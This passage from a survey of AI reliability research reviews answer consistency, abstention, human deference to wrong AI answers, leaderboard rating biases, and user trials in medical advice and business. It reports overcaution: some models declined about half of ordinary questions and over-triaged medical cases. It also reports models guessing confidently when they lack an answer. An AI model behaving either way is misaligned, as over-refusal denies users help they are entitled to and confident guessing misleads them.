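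The 18 models tested answered each question six times, without tools. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole group of questions right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure the five best models averaged 86%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
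| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If errors were spread randomly over attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra would be right 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), and Claude Opus 5.5 about 23%. Both did much better, so their errors must be concentrated on particular questions. On average across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking the model again, a common way to check an answer, would not reveal those errors.

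A user would also have trouble guessing which questions these are. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four questions, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right every time. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, but there were hardly any failures on the other three. Vafa and colleagues found the same problem with the football players. Success on a nearly identical question is still good evidence that the model can do the task, but it doesn't rule out an error on the next one.

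Chatbots also give inconsistent answers to questions about public life. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them in detail. Many answers were accurate, but in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent over time. Some also presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A person who asks once sees a single confident answer and cannot tell whether it was different the day before.

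The 2026 results support the claim that people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where models fail. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was −0.64, so models tended to do worst where people did best. Logical deduction was the hardest kind for people, but models nearly always solved it. Models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The test exaggerates this contrast because it includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

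These results also support the finding that models rarely decline to answer. Of the failed attempts, 95% were wrong answers and only 3% were refusals. But the questions were easy, so a refusal would also have been a failure, and the figures are weak evidence of how models handle questions beyond their ability.

The claim that better models still get easy questions wrong looks much weaker now. In the 2024 study, no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, whereas the best models of 2026 get at least 96% right on questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong. The two tests used different questions, so the gap is not an exact measure of progress, but it is too large to dismiss. On questions about mathematics and following procedures, GPT-6.2 Astra gave 16 correct answers in a row 98% of the time, which comes close to the kind of safe area that Zhou and colleagues could not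 find.

Reasoning, which the 2024 study excluded, accounts for some of the improvement. When the researchers let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its consistency in mathematics and procedures rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On questions about what a picture shows, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position or direction (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Users can therefore foresee many errors from whether a task involves a picture, even if they can't foresee them from how hard it is. They can often catch such errors by looking at the picture, but many are easy to miss at a glance. In 40% of the cases examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

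Hedging in an answer could also alert users to an error. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count how often the models hedged in correct answers, so it is unclear whether users should treat hedging as a warning.

### Whether models now decline when they should

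In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested models on 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. They told the models to answer only if confident. They used the same ratio as Zhou and colleagues, except that partly correct answers also count as failures. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a ratio of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered 16% correctly but had a ratio of 26%.

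The smaller model scores far better on this measure, although its answers were no more reliable. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 got 39 right and about 49 wrong, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16 right and about 22 wrong. If partly correct answers are left out, each model was right a little over 40% of the time when it answered. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave users fewer wrong answers because it attempted fewer questions, so it also gave them fewer right ones.

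Developers have since shown that avoidance need not disappear as models improve. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a later version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest ratio, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and its ratio is about 12/21, or 57%. Claude Fable 5.2 still guesses more often than not when it lacks the right answer, but it has the right answer much more often than the models of 2025 did.

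Declining to answer can keep a model from making things up, but a model can also decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the topics correctly, but Llama-3.1-8B declined more often and so made things up 30% of the time, compared with 59% for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all the questions, which would make them tiresome to use.

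Ideally, a model would decline exactly those questions it can't answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was on the list, the eight models declined between 0% and 63% of the time. Replacing the correct option with another wrong one raised this rate by only about 5 percentage points on average. The rate depended much more on the model than on whether a correct option was available. Users can therefore learn little about a question from such a model's refusal, and even less about whether to trust an answer from a model that never declines.

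### Accepting wrong answers

If a model gives a wrong answer without warning, the user has to notice the error unaided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they did not know. Some could also see an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

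| Measure, with no money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no answer or said "I don't know" (one experiment) | 44% | 3% |
| Answered correctly (three experiments combined) | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Confidence in their answers, out of 100 (one experiment) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

The share of correct answers fell, so some participants must have accepted the model's wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, rather than using it only to fill gaps in their knowledge.

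Having money at stake helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In one of these, participants with money at stake asked for the AI's answer 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 for those without. They said they did not know 8% of the time instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%, still well below the 27% or so that people got right without AI. It also made little difference whether people had asked for help. When the AI's answer appeared automatically and no money was at stake, the share who declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

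These results do not show that AI makes people less accurate in general, because the study used questions the AI got wrong. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest question wrong but often got the others right. Someone who copied answers from a model that got five of the six right would have scored 83%, three times the average of people working alone, so deferring to such a model would have been sensible.

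The experiments do show that participants could not tell that their source was bad. A wrong colour for a turtle looks as plausible as the right one, so this fits the 2024 finding that people catch errors in anagrams but not in geography. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people defer as much on questions they can check, or when the AI is usually right. People can also make the opposite mistake, as when patients ignore a chatbot's correct suggestions.

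### Ratings and leaderboards

If users often miss errors, their ratings of a model can't depend only on its quality. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested what else affects ratings. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, each person read a page that described the model either accurately or as better or worse than it was. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

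Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The description had no clear effect on the quality of what people produced, which depended on which model they used.

The researchers then looked at what made people change their ratings. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

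| Possible cause | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work produced | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in the user's confidence in working with it | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality is distinguishable from zero, perhaps partly because quality was hard to measure. GPT-5 did the marking, and its marks agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who agreed just as weakly with one another. Such noise can hide a real relationship, though the marks were accurate enough to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The other two causes were also more likely to show an effect, because they were measured from the same people's own reports. The study is good evidence that descriptions affect ratings, but weaker evidence that quality doesn't.

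Morabito and colleagues see this as a warning for leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena. A model's reputation can affect the vote if voters know which model they are using. Chatbot Arena therefore shows two answers side by side and hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. That should remove much of the effect, although some voters may recognise a model by its style. Satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product usually lack this protection, because people know what they are using.

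Hiding the models' names does not help voters notice errors. Suppose two models answer the same 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, model A declines to answer and model B answers incorrectly. Voters split evenly when both models are right. On the other questions, they prefer model A when they notice the error, which is 40% of the time, and model B when they don't. Model B then gets 35 + 18 = 53 votes and model A gets 35 + 12 = 47.

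Such leaderboards typically turn votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which

difference in rating = 400 × log₁₀(votes for one / votes for the other)

Here the bold model would lead by about 21 points, even though it gives 30 wrong answers and the other gives none. The order would reverse only if voters noticed more than half of the errors. Crowd workers rated imitations of ChatGPT about as highly as the original despite the imitations' many factual errors, which suggests that voters can miss at least half of the errors on technical subjects.

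A high place on such a leaderboard is therefore better evidence for some uses than for others. Voters can see which of two emails is more polite, but when they compare two explanations of a tax rule, they mostly judge which one reads better, unless they already know the rule or look it up. Morabito and colleagues suggest asking people what they expect of a model before they rate it, so that researchers can separate out the effect of its reputation. To catch errors that voters miss, the people running a leaderboard would also have to check the facts in a sample of the winning answers.

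## Trials that measure what users achieve with a model

People can misjudge a model's answers and still benefit from using it, or like a model that doesn't help them. Researchers therefore measure the benefit by giving a model to some people but not others and comparing the results, as Moreno Casares and colleagues did with GPT-3 and 70 volunteers. Larger trials with better models have since produced very different results. In some, people with a model did much better than people without one, but in a trial of medical advice they did the same or worse, although the models did well on the same cases when tested without users.

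### Medical advice for the public

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people make that decision. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in the autumn of 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Participants imagined that they were the patient in one or two of these scenarios and answered two questions:

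- What should they do? They chose from five options: look after themselves, make a routine appointment with a GP, get urgent primary care, go to A&E, or call an ambulance.
- Which medical conditions did they consider relevant? An answer was correct if it included at least one condition from a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The control group's figures come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* (2026).

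| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 | |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 | |
| Participant's final answer includes one | 34.5 or less | 34.5 or less | 34.5 or less | 47 |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 | |
| Participant chooses the right action | about 43 | about 43 | about 43 | about 43 |

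The control group was clearly better at naming conditions, including the most serious ones. The groups' choices of action did not differ by more than chance would explain, though with 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of around five percentage points in either direction. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was.

In a summary on their project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That is true of naming conditions but overstated for choosing what to do. The chatbot users and the control group did equally badly at that choice, which matters more to a patient's immediate safety.

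### Where the right answers got lost

To see why the models did worse with participants than alone, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out relevant information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

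The models also made mistakes. In two conversations they gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and in two others they started well but added wrong suggestions after users provided more information. One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

It isn't always clear whether the model or the user was at fault. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an inconsistency, but only the one told to get emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, the classic sign of bleeding around the brain. However, the symptoms both described can indicate meningitis, so the advice to lie down was still dangerous.

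Incomplete messages and model errors explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation, but not why participants then left it out of their answers. Even if every correct condition in participants' answers came from the model, at most about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition led to a correct answer (34.5/65.7 for GPT-4o).

Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants' judgement added little. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by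 members of the research team, adds that participants didn't always notice the right diagnosis, or remember it when they wrote their answer.

A rough calculation for GPT-4o shows that participants lost more accuracy by not using the model's correct suggestions than by telling it too little. If they had told the model everything, so that it mentioned a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, but had still used only 52.5% of these mentions, they would have been right about 50% of the time, little better than the control group. If they had told the model no more than they did but used 90% of its correct mentions, they would have been right about 59% of the time.

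The scoring complicates this comparison because it didn't penalize wrong conditions. A participant who copied out every condition the model mentioned would have been right 66% to 73% of the time without understanding any of them. Long lists may also have raised the models' scores when they answered alone, in which case the fall from the models' average of 94.9% to the users' 34.5% overstates what the users lost. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because everyone had to pick one option. Working alone, GPT-4o chose correctly 64.7% of the time, compared with about 43% for its users.

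The people who used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to family or friends for medical purposes.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test medical models with exam questions, which are much cheaper than a trial. To check whether such questions would have predicted their trial's results, Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer in that scenario.

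This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because some of the question sets were tiny. Only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, and scores from so few would correlate poorly with almost anything. The trial also included only three models, which is too few to show whether people get better results from models with better exam scores.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing an action,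 real participants did only 2 to 3 points better on average. How well simulated patients named conditions was unrelated to how well real participants did.

Simulated users also seem too easy to help in other settings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people doing 165 tasks with an AI agent to 31 language models playing the user. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely ambiguous or frustrated, so the agents succeeded more often than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

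*Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (November 2026) found that when describing a page layout for a model to reproduce, people gave the details a few at a time, while most models described the whole layout in their first message. The researchers had difficulty getting models to write instructions the way people do. Results from simulated users, including much of the evidence on vague and incomplete requests, may therefore overstate how helpful models are.

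### Newer models

One objection to the medical trial is that its models were old by the time it appeared in February 2026. A better model should make fewer wrong suggestions for users to rule out, and it could also prompt them for symptoms they leave out.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to see whether they would ask for more information. In July 2026 they sent each model the opening messages of four invented patients, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In 9 of the 12 first replies, the models gave self-care advice before getting any more information. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal, but none of the models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

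A short instruction to ask the most important questions first stopped the models from giving premature advice in all 12 cases. But only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. So developers can easily get a model to ask questions before it advises, but the model may still not ask about the fact that matters. The models were better at recognizing danger once it was mentioned. Without the instruction, they corrected eight of nine unsafe plans, such as going to sleep instead of getting help. The study used four scripted cases and no real users, so it shows that the problem still exists but not how common it is.

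People may not use a model's suggestions even when the model is better. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of doctors, help from GPT-5.4 modestly improved the doctors' advice, but they still did worse than leading models alone. The doctors left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations. If they had included every recommendation it made, their answers would have scored higher than both the ones they gave and GPT-5.4's own. If trained doctors leave out good advice from a 2026 model, the public probably does too, though doctors may be more inclined to trust their own judgement.

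A much larger trial of the public has finished in China, according to a registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025). The researchers planned to enrol 6,360 people. Each would read one of 48 short medical cases, guess the diagnosis and the urgency, and then try again with either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models. The record contains no results. The researchers planned to discard answers completed in under three minutes with a search engine, or in under six with a model. If that rule removes more careless people from the group with the model, it could make the model look better than it is. The trial ended in July 2025, so it can't show what the models of 2026 would do for people.

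### Acting and real illness

Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues were not ill. They had to find the important symptoms in a page of text that also described their diet and family history, and they received £2.25 whether or not they were right. A person in pain already knows where it hurts and has more reason to read the reply carefully. But that person may also be frightened or too unwell to type much, so it is hard to say whether the trial made the chatbots look worse or better.

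Studies of real patients have so far measured other things. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a single-hospital study funded by Google's parent company. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging for a chatbot that interviews the patient, which could address the problem of missing symptoms. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients were better off.

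In *More than Decision Support* (2026), Cao, Ji and colleagues had 25 patients keep a four-week diary of how they used language models. The patients used the models to help them decide what to do, but also for company, to understand medical jargon and to prepare for conversations with doctors. The study didn't measure whether the models' answers were accurate, but it suggests that a trial that measures only whether people decide to call an ambulance misses some of the ways a model might help or harm patients.

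### How the test format affects the result

How well a model judges urgency also depends on how researchers ask. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Their test used 64 variants of only four cases, and the model had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this format mattered, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

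The researchers first wrote 17 cases of their own. Five models scored 70.1% when the message read like a patient's and the models could answer freely, compared with 63.6% in the exam format. For an asthma emergency, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words.

The second experiment used the 60 original cases with six models, and free answers did slightly worse. The last column covers only the four emergencies that the 51.6% figure is based on.

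| Message and form of answer | Right level of urgency, all 60 cases | Urgency underestimated, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

Every answer counted in the 50% included advice to see a doctor the same day. The scale had options for going to the emergency department now and for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but nothing in between, so the markers chose the slower one. The experiments therefore show that a headline error rate can depend heavily on the form of the answer and on how someone marks it, but not that either format makes models safer.

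The choice of cases also affects measured accuracy. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, language models judged urgency correctly in 67.6% of cases designed to represent real use and 57.8% of traditional ones. They were more overcautious with the representative cases, and recognised only 6% of those in which people could safely look after themselves.

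This is a good reason to distrust any exact figure for how well the models did alone in the trial by Bean and colleagues. It is a much weaker objection to the comparison between groups, because the control group read the same scenarios and chose from the same five options. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also used no human participants, so their results can't show what a person with asthma would do after reading a free-text answer.

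### Writing, business advice and exam questions

Other trials have found large gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 university-educated professionals writing tasks from their own line of work, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and other professionals rated their work 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most.

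Business advice had the opposite effect on weaker participants. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya. The businesses included farms, restaurants and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. Half of the owners could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice on WhatsApp, and the rest received ordinary training guides.

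The assistant had no clear effect on average revenues and profits. In the final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Struggling businesses often recover by themselves, but random assignment means this would have happened in both halves of the trial. Both kinds of owner asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different advice to follow.

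*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) most closely compares benchmark scores with what people achieve. It uses 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgements from the MMLU benchmark. In the main study, 650 people answered some questions alone and others with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, and earned 10 cents for each right answer. Some had to try each question on their own before they could use the chatbot.

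In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. People using the smaller model did about as well as that model alone. Chang and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancelled out: people's questions were less complete than benchmark questions, but people also caught some of the model's mistakes, and the smaller model made more of them.

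The choice of model made less difference to users' results than the benchmark suggested. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than the smaller model when each answered without a user. With users, the gap was 9 points when people could use the chatbot immediately and 5 points when they first had to try the question themselves.

Benchmarks can understate a model's ability. When GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, as on many leaderboards, it scored far lower in mathematics than when it could answer freely, presumably because it couldn't write out its working. Across all subjects and both models, letter-only scores differed from users' results by an average of 21 points, and free-answer scores by 10. Even with free answers, the questions that were hard for a model alone were only loosely related to those its users got wrong (the correlation was about 0.45, and random noise alone would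 have left it at 0.88 or more). Training a simulated user on the real conversations improved its predictions of which questions people would get right, so researchers may be able to make simulations more realistic by collecting data from people first.

### What separates gains from failures

The trials differ in what users had to tell the model and what they had to do with its output.

| Trial | What the user started with | What the user did with the output |
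|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | A written assignment | Edited or submitted a draft |
| Chang and colleagues | A complete exam question | Chose one of the listed answers |
| Otis and colleagues | Problems in their own business | Decided which advice to follow |
| Bean and colleagues | A long description of a patient | Picked out the likely conditions and an action |

A writing assignment already contains most of the information the model needs, whereas a patient has to work out which symptoms to mention and a business owner has to know what the problem is. Nobody has run a trial that varies only how much information the user has to supply, but the 2022 test of GPT-3 is consistent with this affecting results, since many of the email prompts lacked necessary facts.

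The kind of output matters at least as much. ChatGPT's draft could replace a weak writer's own, so weaker writers had more to gain. The Kenyan business owners received suggestions, whose value depended on the owners' judgement in acting on them. A draft is also easier to check than advice, since an owner may not find out for months whether cutting prices was a mistake.

Training can supply this judgement. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students were much better able than the public to weigh up a list of diagnoses. They also had more to gain from a model, because Bean and colleagues had chosen common conditions that people can often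 find with a search engine.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than either alone. But where the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Most of these systems were older than today's language models and only sorted things into categories, so the effects may not be the same size for today's models.

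A trial's result also depends on what the people without a model are allowed to use. Bean and colleagues let their control group search the web, which is a fair comparison for a patient with a phone. In *ChatBench*, the people working alone were supposed to answer from their own knowledge, so the gains in mathematics show that GPT-4o is better than no help. A search engine might have provided some of the same benefit.

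## Whether following instructions shows broad understanding

Benchmarks and trials only cover tasks that someone chose to test. To guess what a language model will do with other requests, people tend to reason about it as they would about a new colleague. Someone who can draft a contract, explain a blood test and repair a spreadsheet on request presumably understands some law, medicine and bookkeeping, and will cope with related questions too. Applied to a model, the reasoning goes:

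1. The model carries out many kinds of instruction.
2. A person who did so would understand the subjects involved, and the same goes for a model.
3. Therefore, the model understands those subjects.

The first premise is safe for the leading models of 2026, while the second is disputed. The second is roughly true of people, but models learn so differently that the same work may be good evidence of understanding from a person and weak evidence from a model.

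"Understand" can also mean several things. A dog that fetches the slippers on command has recognised the command. A receptionist who passes on a message that a tenant has assigned the lease understands the sentence well enough to reword it. The solicitor who gets the message understands the subject and knows who now owes the rent. Moreno Casares and colleagues tested only whether GPT-3 could recognise a command, but inferring broad understanding requires evidence that it understands the subject. Following instructions is poor evidence of that on its own, since the LIMA experiment produced this behaviour with only 1,000 training examples. The evidence has to come from the quality of the work.

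### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They defined meaning as the relation between a language's form, which is its marks or sounds, and what a speaker wants to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. A model that only predicts text is trained on the form alone.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it knows nothing about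 bears or sticks except how the words are used.

The argument makes one claim about meaning and another about behaviour, and the evidence has gone against the second. Bender and Koller showed that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no model trained purely on text could solve such problems. GPT-3, announced the same year, got two-digit additions right almost every time when the prompt included examples. Part of the reason may be that the octopus in their thought experiment had only two people's messages to learn from, while GPT-3's training text contained a great deal about sums, sticks and bears.

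A defender can still say that even if the octopus gave perfect advice about the bear, the advice would mean nothing to it. But this version of the argument no longer predicts which requests a model will get wrong. The argument also applies less directly to recent models, because many have learned from images and from whether their programs ran, as well as from text.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

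A teacher can usually use a definition and a few examples to check whether a student understands haikus, without asking about every possible poem. This works because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake every time, so the teacher can find it with one good question.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this into a precise condition. An interpretation *f* of a concept labels every example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might hold,

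*f* = *f*\* on all of *S* implies *f* = *f*\* everywhere.

An exam that works for people is only guaranteed to catch misunderstandings that a person might have. If models can misunderstand a concept in other ways, they can pass the exam and still get the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could use the concepts they could define. The models first defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by judging examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. They failed 40% of the time at both producing and editing. The reported failure rate for judging examples is 55%, but on a scale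 where 100% means guessing, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that it didn't. It is hard to imagine a person doing all three. Other failures are weaker evidence that the models lack understanding. Many students who know the definition of a strictly dominant strategy would struggle to construct a game in which only certain players have one, and experts can disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias. The main experiment had no human comparison group, so the 40% doesn't show how much worse the models were than people who could give the same definitions.

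Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, less than 2% of the time. In another test, models wrote new questions based on ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and marked the answers. On average, the marks were wrong about 31% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the two worst models on the first test and among the three best on the second, so the tests can't both be good measures of a single ability to understand.

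### Common tasks and rare ones

A second line of evidence starts from what models are trained to do. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a system trained to predict internet text would do better at tasks that appear often in that text, even when rarer tasks are no harder. They tested this by giving GPT-4 common and rare versions of the same tasks.

| Task | Common version | Correct | Rare version | Correct |
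|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a message in a shift cipher | Letters moved 3 places | 76% | Letters moved 2 places | 2% |
| Make a word from a list of words | First letter of each | 76% | Second letter of each | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 × *x* + 32 | 33% | 7/5 × *x* + 31 | 0% |
| Encode a sentence in a secret language | Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | Invented, with the ending "-uv" | 13% |

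Writers often use the cipher that shifts letters three places as an example because Julius Caesar used it. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Spelling doesn't explain the differences, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of the words correctly in a separate test.

Accuracy also depended on the wording of the answer. With a cipher that moves letters 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of jumbled ones. When it failed, it often wrote a different but fluent sentence. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", encoded with a 12-place shift, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

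These results are a direct counterexample to the second premise. A person who decodes a three-place cipher has presumably grasped the method and can decode a two-place one, but GPT-4's success with the first was almost no evidence that it could do the second. However, McCoy and colleagues claimed only that when language models make errors, the errors follow this pattern, not that such tasks are impossible for them.

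McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model made words from second letters correctly 99.9% of the time, and the gap between common and rare versions disappeared on all the original tasks. To check whether the tasks had become too easy, the researchers made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. The likelihood of the answer also still mattered, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The effect had shrunk a lot in a year but had not disappeared.

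### Evidence from 2026

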